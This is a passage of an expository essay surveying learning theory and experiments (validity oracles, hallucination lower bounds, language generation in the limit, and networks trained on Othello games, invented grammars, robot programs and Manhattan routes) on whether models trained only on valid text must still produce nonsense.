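They illustrate the conflict with a shaded region of valid points and a model that can only spread its probability evenly over a rectangle. Suppose, for example, that only the left column and bottom row of a 10 by 10 grid are valid, and that the data fall evenly on those 19 squares. The smallest rectangle that contains all the data is the whole grid, so a model fitted by maximum likelihood produces an invalid square 81 per cent of the time. A rectangle that covers only the left column never produces an invalid square, but it misses nine of the 19 valid ones.

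The whole grid always has a lower ordinary log loss than the column, whose loss is infinite because it gives nine valid squares a probability of zero. Hanneke and colleagues cap the loss from any single example, so a model can leave something out and still have a finite loss. With a cap of 5 nats, the column's average loss is 3.58 nats, lower than the whole grid's 4.61. With a cap of 10 nats, the column's loss rises to 5.95 and the whole grid's is again lower. A cap can therefore give a model that produces only valid squares the lower loss, but only by accident, since the loss still contains no information about which squares are valid.

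Mathematical formulas in the typesetting language LaTeX present the same choice. Every opening brace needs a closing one, and a model that remembers only the last few characters can't keep track of nested braces. It can still avoid writing invalid formulas by never nesting braces and always closing them quickly. It would then predict real formulas less well, but it would be the better model for some purposes.

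### Asking which outputs are invalid

Valid examples alone don't show which texts are invalid, so Hanneke and colleagues give the learner an oracle it can query to check whether any given text is invalid. The oracle could be a LaTeX compiler for formulas or a human reader for sentences. The learner must almost never write anything invalid, and its coverage must nearly match that of the best fully valid model in some class.

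The number of questions a learner needs to ask depends on whether it has to return a model from that class. Suppose every model in the class says "Hello" half the time and a second phrase otherwise, and the second phrase differs for each model. People only say "Hello", and all but one of the other phrases are gibberish. To return a model from the class, the learner has to find the one sensible second phrase, and it may have to ask about nearly every phrase to do so. If it could return any model, it could return one that always says "Hello".

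Hanneke and colleagues prove that the search can be exponentially long even for simple classes. One can picture their proof as a problem about recipes:

- There are d ingredients, and people only ever write about dishes with a single ingredient.
- Every dish with fewer than d/6 ingredients is fine. A larger dish is fine only if all its ingredients come from a secret list of d/3.
- Each model in the class has its own list, and it makes up a dish by including or leaving out each ingredient on the list at random.

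To do nearly as well as the best valid model, the learner has to find the secret list. The training examples don't help, because all the ingredients are equally common in them. Questions about small dishes don't help either, because the answer is always the same. A family of e^(d/216) lists, where d is the number of ingredients, can overlap so little that each question about a larger dish eliminates at most one of them. With 10,000 ingredients, that is about 10²⁰ lists.

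If the learner may return something outside the class, a polynomial number of questions is enough. The algorithm works like this:

1. Among the models that give zero probability to every text on a list of known invalid texts, choose the one with the lowest loss on real text. The list starts empty.
2. Draw a batch of texts from this model and ask the oracle about each of them.
3. If none is invalid, return the model. Otherwise add the invalid texts to the list and go back to step 1.
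4. If this hasn't succeeded after a fixed number of rounds, pick one of the models tried so far at random and filter its output. Keep a text only if some later model could also have written it, and otherwise output a text already known to be valid.

The filter in step 4 works because text that two models from different rounds could both write is nearly always valid. Suppose the round 3 model often wrote nonsense that the round 8 model could also write. The round 3 batch would then almost certainly have contained some of this nonsense, which would have gone on the list, so the learner could not have chosen the round 8 model. The filter also removes little real text. A text fails only if the chosen model was the last one that could write it, and each text has only one last model. With 1,000 rounds, choosing the model at random therefore loses at most a thousandth of human writing on average.

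The number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate models, so feedback on a model's own output can remove nonsense with fairly few questions. But the algorithm doesn't apply directly to today's language models, because step 1 requires models that give some texts a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax never does. Hanneke and colleagues also analyse a version that tolerates a small share of invalid output. It needs a reasonable amount of data, but it was an open question whether any algorithm can do the same in a reasonable computing time.

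Hanneke and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks write more realistic text than trigram models. One network that imitated the source code of Wikipedia pages left quotation marks unmatched and linked to an article called "Vatican Oriolean Diet". A reader can see that a quotation mark is missing, but they couldn't tell whether the article existed without looking it up.

### Recognising errors and making them

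Only some errors are easy to recognise from a pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove an inequality that relates how well a model can recognise errors to how often it makes them. They study plausible falsehoods, but the proof also works for other ways of dividing texts into valid ones and errors.

They start from a test called Is-It-Valid. Half the items in the test are real texts, all of them valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The task is to tell which is which. Any language model can take the test, because one can count a text as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If all the training text is valid, then

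err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_iiv is the share of test items it gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes one of the texts it would call valid and how often people write one of those texts.

Suppose a model gets 2 per cent of the test wrong, δ is 0.5 per cent, and errors outnumber valid texts so heavily that |V|/|E| is negligible. Then at least 2 × 2 − 0.5 = 3.5 per cent of what it writes is wrong.

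The proof considers the two ways a model can fail the test. The first is to accept an error, which means giving it a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model writes an accepted error at least twice as often as it appears there. The second is to reject valid texts. Valid texts make up only half of the test, so people write the rejected ones twice as often as they appear in it. A well-calibrated model must give rejected texts, taken together, about as much probability as people do. But each rejected text gets at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones among them get at most |V|/|E| in total, and the rest of the probability must go to errors.

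For example, a model that has never seen a person's birthday has 365 possible statements to choose from, one true and 364 false. If it gives each date a probability of 1/365, every date falls just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. It therefore classifies the false statements correctly but misclassifies the true one, which makes up half the test. The miscalibration is zero, so the error rate must be at least 2 × 50 per cent minus 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7 per cent.

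Log loss tends to keep δ small. If a model writes the texts above the threshold too often, scaling all their probabilities down slightly would lower the loss at a rate of exactly δ. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore finish training with δ near zero. Kalai and colleagues show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training with reinforcement learning, and less so afterwards.

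The inequality gives a minimum error rate, so it can be used to prove that a model makes errors but not that it makes few. It also doesn't make errors inevitable. A model that memorises the training texts makes none, which the inequality allows because δ is large when a model never writes the valid texts it hasn't seen. A model that matches human writing exactly also makes none, but it would need a prohibitive amount of training data. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering only what it can find in a question-and-answer database or work out with a calculator, and saying "I don't know" to everything else.

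The theorem also holds for any model fitted to the distribution of text, whether or not it writes one token at a time, so changing the order in which a model writes its words wouldn't remove the errors the theorem describes. If some version of Summers-Stay's complaint about the training objective is sound, the fault would be in fitting a distribution from limited evidence, and predicting the next token is only one way to do that.

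### Spelling, birthdays and sense

The inequality explains why language models rarely misspell words but often invent birthdays. Spelling has patterns, and a model that has learned them can recognise "Greatings" as a mistake without having seen it before. Its err_iiv is then close to zero, so the theorem no longer implies that it must make mistakes. Birthdays have no pattern, so a model can't use the rest of the training text to recognise a wrong one.

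Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved the case of facts that follow no pattern. They build on an estimate by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good that the probability of the next observation being new is roughly the share of observations that have occurred exactly once. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 birthday notices, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. Then about 20 per cent of future notices will be about people who aren't in the corpus. A calibrated model has to produce such notices about as often as people do, but it can only guess the dates.

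Kalai and colleagues extend this result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They also state how much to subtract from the estimated error rate because the sample is finite. With 100 million training examples, a 20 per cent share of facts seen once and perfect calibration, their formula guarantees an error rate of at least about 18 per cent on birthdays. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8 per cent. It falls because the estimate is less certain, so the drop doesn't show whether smaller corpora lead to fewer mistakes.

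But all of this concerns falsehoods that anyone can understand, such as Kalai and Vempala's made-up sentence about Alexa Wilkins eating a tuna sandwich last Tuesday.

Neither paper establishes whether nonsense is more like a misspelling or a wrong birthday, so any answer is an inference. Category mistakes look more like misspellings. A reader can see what is wrong with "Arguments carry gravel" without having seen the sentence before or looking anything up, and the fact that arguments have no mass rules out thousands of other sentences. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on what they call systematic facts, which follow from rules a model could learn.

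Kalai and Vempala consider summaries and translations, in which a model may add details that aren't in the source. They see no clear statistical reason why a model must do this, because anyone who can detect these additions by comparing the two texts can also filter them out. A similar argument applies to incoherence, such as a story that contradicts its own beginning, because all the evidence is in the text. Noticing the contradiction may still take a good memory and a lot of computation, for example if a character who died in chapter 2 is alive in chapter 30.

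The statistical argument therefore gives little reason to expect nonsense from a model that can represent the relevant patterns, but a model that can't represent them may still produce it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two openings, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", which continue with "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, which are "out of" in both cases, so it can't match the pronouns, and Kalai and colleagues prove that it goes wrong at least half the time. As in the corpus of arguments and lorries, the model can't use the word that determines the answer. If this inference is right, nonsense should become rarer as models improve, while invented birthdays should persist for as long as models are trained only to predict text.

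Kalai and colleagues write that state-of-the-art models rarely produce nonsense, and they leave it out of their main analysis. The theorem still holds with nonsense included if err counts both falsehoods and nonsense, and the test includes falsehoods but not nonsense. It then sets a minimum for the two combined, but not for nonsense alone.

One could also apply the inequality to nonsense by letting V be the meaningful texts, true or false, and E the meaningless ones. The result depends heavily on which nonsense goes into E. If E contains every meaningless string of 20 tokens, nearly all of it is word salad, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the threshold is about 10⁻⁹⁴. Almost any trained model assigns real sentences a higher probability than that, so it passes the test easily and the minimum is about zero. To get an informative result, one would have to restrict E to grammatical sentences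 that are hard to distinguish from meaningful ones but still far outnumber them. Accuracy on such a test is loosely related to accuracy on minimal pairs, in which only one of two nearly identical sentences makes sense.

### A learner that eventually stops making mistakes

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, drop the requirement that a learner imitate how often people write each text. They study a game between a learner and an opponent who both know an infinite numbered list of languages. A language here is an infinite set of strings, such as all the meaningful texts in English. The opponent secretly picks one language and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the learner writes a string, but nobody tells it whether the string is right. The learner wins if, from some point on, everything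 it writes is new and belongs to the secret language.

The game is a variation on one that Mark Gold introduced in 1967, in which the learner has to name the secret language. Gold proved that this is impossible in general, even for simple families of languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate the difficulty with numbers instead of strings. The possible languages are all sequences of evenly spaced whole numbers, some with a starting point and some that continue for ever in both directions. The opponent reveals 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Eventually the learner has to guess "every number from 0 upwards", since that may be the secret language. The opponent then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "every number from −1 upwards", then reveals −2. If this goes on for ever, the opponent reveals every whole number, positive and negative, and the learner is wrong infinitely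 often.

But writing valid numbers in this game is easy. If the learner has seen 5 and 8, then 11, 14 and 17 must also belong to the secret sequence. The learner can continue in steps of 3 forever without finding out where the sequence starts or whether it also contains the numbers in between.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that the learner can win the writing game for every list of languages numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose the list begins with all positive whole numbers, the even numbers, the multiples of 3, the multiples of 4 and the multiples of 5, and that the secret language is the even numbers. At step 1 the learner considers only the first language on the list, at step 2 the first two, and so on. It discards any language that lacks a number the opponent has revealed. A remaining language is "critical" if every remaining language before it on the list contains all of its numbers.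 The learner takes the last critical language and writes the smallest number in it that the opponent hasn't revealed.

| Step | Number revealed | Languages that still fit | Last critical language | Learner writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | All numbers | All numbers | 1 (wrong) |
| 2 | 24 | All, even | Even | 2 |
| 3 | 36 | All, even, multiples of 3 | Even | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | All, even, multiples of 4 | Multiples of 4 | 4 |
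| 5 | 2 | All, even | Even | 4 |

At step 3 the multiples of 3 fit everything the learner has seen, but they aren't critical, because some of them are odd. At step 4 the learner switches to the multiples of 4. This is the wrong language, but it does no harm, since every multiple of 4 is even. (A small change to the algorithm stops it from repeating itself.)

The same reasoning works for any list. If a language earlier in the list than the secret one doesn't contain all of it, the opponent eventually reveals a missing string and the learner discards that language. Only finitely many languages come before the secret one, so after some point all those that remain contain it, and the secret language is critical from then on. Any critical language further down the list must lie inside the secret one. The learner therefore chooses either the secret language or a part of it, so everything the learner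 writes is valid.

A simpler learner would take the first language on the list and move to the next only when an example rules it out. In the table, it would stay with "all numbers" forever, because no even number can show that odd numbers are invalid. The successful learner avoids this by preferring the smaller of two languages when both fit the examples.

Valid examples can be enough for a learner to avoid nonsense, even when an opponent chooses their order and nobody gives feedback. This is a serious objection to the general idea that a learner must see nonsense to avoid it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend the result to prompts, where the learner has to complete a given opening, as long as the opening has arbitrarily long continuations in every language on the list.

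However, the theorem does not imply that next-token training would also succeed, because its algorithm works differently, without probabilities, a loss or a gradient. The algorithm also needs a list of languages that is certain to include the secret one, and a way to check whether any string belongs to any language on the list. For meaningful English, this would amount to a numbered list of theories of meaning, one of them exactly right. There is generally no limit on how long the algorithm may take to stop making mistakes, and it never detects that it has stopped.

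How many examples a learner needs depends on the list of possible languages. For the evenly spaced sequences, two are enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for any finite list, some fixed number of examples is enough whichever language the opponent picks. But they describe an infinite list for which no fixed number is enough. Each language on it is an evenly spaced sequence plus a finite set of arbitrary extra numbers, so however many examples the learner has seen, all of them might be extras. The learner can still win eventually by taking the two largest numbers so far and continuing with the same gap, because the opponent must run out of extras. According to *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Li, Raman and Tewari have since studied how many distinct examples a learner needs, and whether one number is enough for every language on a list.

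Real languages arguably have extras too, namely idioms. "Carry the day" makes sense, but a learner that treated it as part of a pattern might write "carry the afternoon".

### The price in breadth

The learner in the game can win while writing very little of the language. If the five languages in the example were the whole list, it wouldn't need any examples. Every multiple of 60 belongs to all five, so it could write 60, 120, 180 and so on and never be wrong. But it would write only one in 30 of the even numbers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan observe that their algorithm tends to write too broadly at first and make mistakes, and later may keep narrowing its range to avoid them. Machine-learning researchers call this narrowing mode collapse. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a learner could have both validity and breadth.

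Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that for most interesting lists of candidate languages, a learner can't both avoid invalid strings and remain able to write every unseen valid one. In their version, the examples are drawn at random from the secret language rather than chosen by an opponent. They call a learner consistent if the probability that it could write anything invalid or already seen tends to zero as the examples accumulate. It has breadth if the probability that it could write every unseen valid string tends to one. If no learner can name the secret language in Gold's game, then no learner in a very broad class can both be consistent and have breadth.

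The reason is that a generator with both properties could be used to identify the secret language, which Gold showed to be impossible. If the generator can write exactly the strings of that language, and one can check whether it can write a given string, then one can find the language by comparing the strings it can write with the languages on the list. (The full proof takes more work because the examples are random.) The argument needs the check to be possible, and Kalavasis and colleagues prove that it always is for programs that, like language models, write one token at a time with a finite amount of computation per token.

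In a strict sense, the theorem proves that language models must either write nonsense or leave out part of the language. But its definitions depend only on whether a probability is zero, which it never is with a softmax. A language model sampled from its full distribution can therefore produce any string, so it has complete breadth and can never be consistent, whatever its training. The theorem sets no minimum on how often such a model writes nonsense.

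Kalavasis and colleagues relate breadth and consistency to the two directions of the KL divergence. The forward KL is infinite when a model lacks breadth, and the reverse KL is infinite when it is inconsistent. Minimising log loss minimises the forward KL, so it favours breadth, whereas the learner in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game favours consistency.

Kalavasis and colleagues considered two slightly weaker demands for breadth. One lets the generator leave out any finite number of valid strings. The other lets it make some mistakes, provided that its range is still closer to the secret language than to any other on the list. For generators that eventually settle on a fixed range, the same lists remain impossible under either demand. According to *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024), Charikar and Pabbaraju have worked out exactly which lists allow a related aim called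 exhaustive generation.

Missing only finitely many strings is still a very strict standard. *Language Generation in the Limit*, the abstract of a Fields Institute talk on joint work with Mullainathan and Fan Wei, describes more recent work that measures breadth by density. Density is roughly the share of a language that a generator covers, counted along a fixed ordering of its strings. The learner that writes only multiples of 60 has a density of 1/30 in the even numbers, while one that left out every hundredth even number would have a density of 99/100. Both fail the strict test, but the second would be far more useful for most purposes.

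A learner can also achieve validity quickly if it doesn't need breadth. For every numbered list of infinite languages, Kalavasis and colleagues give a learner whose probability of failure shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. The rate depends on the secret language and on how often each string turns up, so the result doesn't determine how many pages of English would be enough.

The conflict disappears if the learner also sees strings from outside the language, marked as invalid. Even the simple strategy of working down the list then succeeds. In the example, a single odd number marked "invalid" would rule out the language of all numbers, and the learner would move on to the even numbers and stay there. With enough examples of both kinds, every wrong language before the secret one fails, either because it lacks a valid string or because it contains an invalid one. Kalavasis and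 colleagues prove that consistency and breadth are then possible together for every numbered list. They suggest that post-training feedback, which marks some of a model's outputs as bad, could reduce hallucination without narrowing what the model writes.

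## Experiments in games, grammars and programs, where every output can be checked

Researchers can generate training data in which every sequence obeys the rules of a board game, a street map or an invented grammar, whereas nobody can certify that every page of an English corpus makes sense. The researchers train a network to predict the next token in these sequences, then have a program check what the network writes. Sequences that obey the rules stand in for meaningful sentences, so the nonsense rate is the share of outputs that break the rules.

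*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026), the most recent experiment of this kind, studied a network trained only on legal routes through Manhattan. Under full sampling, on journeys mostly longer than those in its training data, 8.5 per cent of its routes included a turn into a street that doesn't exist. The softmax gives every illegal turn some probability, but that explains little of this error rate. Only 6 per cent of the illegal turns came at points where all the illegal turns together had a probability below 0.1 per cent. So invalid output can be more than a rare accident of sampling, even when all the training data is valid. Other networks trained on valid data have done much better or much worse, and the differences between them suggest some reasons.

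### Legal moves in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained two versions of an 8-layer network on lists of moves, one from synthetic games made of random legal moves and the other from championship games. The lists used 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and included neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Li and colleagues then gave each version the beginning of an unseen game and checked whether the move it rated most probable was legal.

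| Training games | Illegal top choices |
|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 93.29% |
| Championship, about 112,000 games | 5.17% |
| Synthetic, 20 million games | 0.01% |

Memorisation can't explain the low error rate for synthetic games. Black has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games that never began with one of them, C5. This removed a quarter of all possible games from the training data, yet the error rate was only 0.02 per cent. The network also seems to keep track of the board. A probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations, labelled each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent on an untrained network. When Li and colleagues altered the activations so that the probe labelled one disc as the other colour, the network's predicted moves changed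 to fit the altered board.

These error rates are for single moves and count only the network's top choice. A network can assign the highest probability to a legal move and still assign some to illegal ones, so sampling from its full distribution would probably produce more errors.

The championship network's error rate is about 500 times as high, and there are two plausible reasons. It had less than a hundredth as many games to learn from, and those games were less varied. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) notes that the synthetic games choose uniformly among the legal moves, so bad moves turn up as often as good ones. Champions avoid bad moves, so a network trained only on their games has little direct evidence that terrible moves are legal, because its data lacks both terrible and illegal moves. The two sets of games differ in both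 size and variety, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested both networks on whole games, sometimes replacing a network's move with a different legal one. Without replacements, every game was legal. If the network always plays its top choice, this is less impressive than it sounds, because it then plays the same game every time from the same opening. With a 1 per cent chance of a random replacement at each move, only 66 per cent of the championship network's games were legal. About 55 per cent of 60-move games would have had no replacement, so most of the games that did have one must have included an illegal move. With a 10 per cent chance, 5 per cent of the championship network's games were legal, compared with 97 per cent of the synthetic network's.

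Every replacement was a legal move, so the championship network was always continuing a valid game. It failed because the game was unlike any a champion would play.

### Strings from invented grammars

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) measured something closer to the nonsense rate, because they checked complete strings drawn with full sampling. They made up their own context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for replacing one symbol with several others. Each string starts as a single symbol and goes through six rounds of replacement, until only the digits 1, 2 and 3 remain. In one of the grammars, the symbol 8 can become "3 1 1", "1 2" or "3 3 1", and the symbol 9 can become "1 2 1", "3 3" or "1 1". A reader who meets "3 3 1" can't tell whether it is a complete 8 or a 9 followed by the start of something else. The answer may depend on digits much further along,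 and a typical string has a few hundred digits.

Valid strings are extremely rare among all possible ones. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the hardest grammar probably has more than 10⁸⁰ valid strings, but there are over 10¹⁴⁰ possible strings of 300 or more digits. A program that chose digits at random would almost never write a valid string.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks with 86 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 4.9 billion tokens of valid strings. The networks then wrote strings from scratch and completed strings from their first 50 digits. A program checked the results, and most fitted the grammar. The networks also wrote a wide variety of strings, not just a few easy ones. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated the entropy, which measures how varied a source of text is, at 268 bits for the hardest grammar and 270 bits for the output of their best network on it. This is good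 evidence that a network trained only to predict the next token can write mostly valid strings while covering a broad range of them, at least when it can represent the rules.

With an invented grammar, researchers can use the excess loss to estimate an upper limit on the nonsense rate, which nobody can do for English. Allen-Zhu and Li wrote the grammars, so they could calculate the true probability of every next digit and compare it with the network's. On the hardest grammar, the original GPT-2 design had an excess loss of 0.00455 per token. At the median length of about 247 digits, and assuming they used natural logarithms, this limits the nonsense rate to roughly 68 per cent. A variant that uses the distances between tokens instead of their absolute positions had an excess loss of 0.00043, which lowers the limit to about 10 per cent. Both networks had the same kind of training data and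 the same training objective, so a change in design alone can greatly reduce this limit. Size also matters, because networks much smaller than these couldn't learn the hardest grammar at all.

The networks often failed when the opening they had to continue contained mistakes. Allen-Zhu and Li took valid openings and gave each digit a 15 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one. Networks trained only on valid strings then wrote a continuation that suited the original opening about 30 per cent of the time. When some or all of the training strings contained errors, this rose to between 60 and 82 per cent, depending on the kind of error. These results are for low temperatures.

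Under full sampling, however, networks trained partly on faulty strings wrote faulty strings from scratch about as often as they had seen them. They mostly continued correct openings correctly, but always continued faulty ones with more faults. Allen-Zhu and Li call this a "mode switch". This suggests a drawback of training only on meaningful text, since a network that has never seen a mistake has not been trained to recover from its own. But a 50-digit opening with a 15 per cent replacement rate has seven or eight random digits, which is a much harsher test than a single mistake.

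### Programs that have to fit their context

The Othello and grammar experiments test whether a sequence follows fixed rules of form. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) instead tested whether a network writes something that fits what came before. They trained a network with 350 million parameters on 500,000 programs in a simple language for steering a robot around an 8 by 8 grid. The language's five instructions move the robot forward, turn it left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. Each training example had five pairs of grids showing the robot's world, followed by a program that turns the first grid in each pair into the second.

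In the test, the network received five new pairs of grids and wrote a program, always choosing its most probable instruction. Jin and Rinard let it choose only program tokens, so everything it wrote would run. On 10,000 sets of grids, 92.4 per cent of its programs fitted the grids. The other 7.6 per cent resemble the "GPT swerve", because each would fit some other set of grids.

Jin and Rinard don't give a score for an untrained network, but the early stages of training offer a useful comparison. For the first half of training, only about 10 per cent of the programs were correct. At one point the network wrote the same program whatever the grids showed, which was nine instructions in a row to pick up a marker. Between the halfway point and the three-quarter mark its programs became much more varied, but the share that were correct rose only to 25 per cent. That share then climbed to over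 90 per cent in the last quarter, although the network's loss in predicting the program text kept falling at the same pace as before. So a network can get much better at writing text that fits its context without its loss falling any faster.

The training text never showed where the robot was halfway through a program. Jin and Rinard used probes to check whether the network tracked this anyway. A probe that read the network's activations while it wrote could recover the robot's direction, its position and whether it faced an obstacle, with a combined accuracy of 79 per cent. But the network might simply store the instructions it has written, and the probe might learn what they do. To test this, Jin and Rinard swapped the meanings of the instructions, making "turn right" mean "move", for instance, and trained a new probe to track the robot under the new meanings. If the activations held only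 a list of instructions, a probe should learn either set of meanings equally well. The new probe reached only 67 per cent. Jin and Rinard conclude that the network had learned something about what the instructions do, even though it was trained only to predict text.

### Routes through Manhattan

The network that Beckmann and colleagues examined came from Vafa and colleagues, who had represented Manhattan's streets as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links. Each route is a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The three training sets contained 2.9 million shortest paths, 31 million "noisy" shortest paths (with street lengths varied at random to imitate traffic) and 91 million random walks. The network trained on shortest paths had 89 million parameters, and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

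For all three trained networks, the top choice for the next turn was legal nearly 100 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for an untrained network. When the trained networks always took their top choice, 96 to 99 per cent of their whole routes between unseen pairs of places were legal.

Vafa and colleagues argue that testing single moves can be very misleading. They imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full. But it would break the rules in almost every complete game, since it would choose full columns near the end.

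They therefore devised a test that compares two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination ahead. Any legal continuation of one route is also legal after the other. They sampled 30 continuations of the first route and checked whether the network gave every step of each one a probability above 1 per cent after the second route. The network trained on random walks passed in half of the cases, and the other two networks passed in 10 per cent or less.

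Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from 6,400 routes sampled from the random-walk network. Whenever a route took a turn that didn't exist, they added a street to account for it. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing above other streets. When they put random errors into genuine routes at the same rate, the map drawn from those looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the network had not learned the street plan.

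Detours had the same effect as the replaced moves in Othello. At each step, with a fixed probability, Vafa and colleagues replaced the turn the network chose with a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. The table shows the share of whole routes that were valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
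| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The table also helps answer a question that the Othello games left open, whether the variety of examples matters more than their number. The noisy set had ten times as many routes as the set of shortest paths, and a much larger network was trained on it, but that network handled detours no better. The network trained on random walks, which go to places a sensible driver would not, handled detours far better. Variety therefore seems to matter more, though the random walks were also the largest set.

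### A wrong map or a lost driver?

Beckmann and colleagues disagree with Vafa and colleagues about why the random-walk network makes mistakes. They think its internal map is good but its record of the current position is sometimes wrong. They could identify the current intersection from the network's activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. When they replaced the activation pattern for one intersection with the pattern for another, the network usually chose the turn that led to the destination from the new intersection.

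They attribute the errors to overlap between the patterns. The network has to represent more than 4,500 intersections with far fewer independent numbers, so each pattern partly resembles many others. This is usually harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, and mistaking one for another often still gives a legal turn. The network can also use its earlier positions to recover its correct location. But when the pattern for the true intersection is weak, the pattern for a very different one can be stronger, and the network then takes a turn that would be legal somewhere else.

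Illegal turns happen mostly in situations that training hardly covered. The test journeys had a median length of 32 moves, compared with 9 in training. The training data contained almost no positions at least 60 moves into a route with at least 20 still to go. Such positions made up 5.4 per cent of those in the test but accounted for 57 per cent of the illegal turns. Detours cause errors for the same reason, according to Beckmann and colleagues. A single forced turn does no particular harm, but many leave the taxi far from its destination late in the route.

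The best evidence for their explanation is that acting on the supposed cause reduced the errors. When they strengthened the pattern for the correct intersection after every move, the share of routes with an illegal turn fell from 8.5 to 2.7 per cent. A wrong map would be hard to correct this way. The failed comparisons of two routes don't show a wrong map either, because the network's activations correctly identified the shared intersection in all 146 pairs they inspected. But this defence applies only to the network trained on random walks. For the networks trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths, they could reliably identify only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections, so Vafa and colleagues may well be right about those networks.

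Vafa and colleagues report that 20 per cent of the random-walk network's routes were invalid, rather than 8.5 per cent. The two figures probably measure different things. A route that stops in the wrong place also breaks the rules of the task, and Beckmann and colleagues report that only 81 per cent of the routes reached their destination.

The larger network was no better than one with the same number of layers, each about a quarter as wide, which made an illegal turn on only 3.3 per cent of the test routes. Beckmann and colleagues then compared this smaller network with another of the same size, also trained on random walks, whose training objective included predicting its own next internal state as well as the next token. That network made an illegal turn on 2.7 per cent of the routes, a small difference. The comparison comes close to testing whether the training objective causes nonsense,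 but the added objective doesn't directly penalise invalid routes.

### From street maps to English

Some of these findings should apply to ordinary language. The experiments show that a network can learn rules it was never told, follow them in sequences it has never seen, and still break them when a valid context is unlike its training data. English grammar is unlikely to be the main obstacle to writing only meaningful sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li report that small networks, with about 100,000 parameters, can learn a grammar derived from real English sentences. Those sentences are shorter and less ambiguous than the strings from their invented grammars.

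Vafa and colleagues also tried a puzzle in English, in which statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1" gradually determine where three people sit. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed all the seats. But when two different sets of statements left the same arrangements open, its answers about which further statements were possible were consistent only 21 per cent of the time. This test concerns incoherence more than category mistakes, and it measures how a model judges statements, not what it writes. GPT-4 is also an old model, and it had been through post-training.

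The results on variety are harder to apply to English. People write with a purpose, as champions play to win, so they leave out countless meaningful sentences that nobody has a reason to write. "The dentist keeps nine doorknobs in Utrecht" is probably one of them. A corpus doesn't show whether such a sentence is missing because it is pointless or because it is meaningless, just as championship games don't show whether a missing move is bad or illegal. But people also write fairy tales, jokes and accounts of dreams, which combine words in ways that practical writing doesn't. Nobody knows whether English text as a whole is more like the championship games or the random ones.

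The artificial worlds also differ from English in being small and closed. The random walks used for training contained 4.7 billion tokens and covered each link between intersections nearly half a million times on average. Most combinations of English words never occur in any corpus, so a model has to infer from other combinations which of them make sense. English also has no complete list of rules to learn, because writers keep finding new uses for old words. But later words can make an odd English sentence acceptable, which is impossible for a route that uses a non-existent street.

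Finally, no program can check whether a text means anything. Allen-Zhu and Li could test more than 20,000 strings from each network and know for certain which were valid. For English, people or other models have to judge, and they will disagree about cases like the tree that forgave the boy. If a model wrote one meaningless sentence in 10,000, the rate at which the best Othello network chose illegal moves, those disagreements could easily hide it.

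## Small models trained on simple, coherent stories

The closest English equivalent to these artificial worlds is a collection of children's stories. For *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write millions of very simple stories, then trained much smaller models only on these. Nobody has checked that every story makes sense, but the collection comes far closer to being entirely meaningful than a web crawl does. The better models wrote coherent stories, which models of the same size trained on web pages mostly don't. The weakest TinyStories models often wrote grammatical sentences that made no sense.

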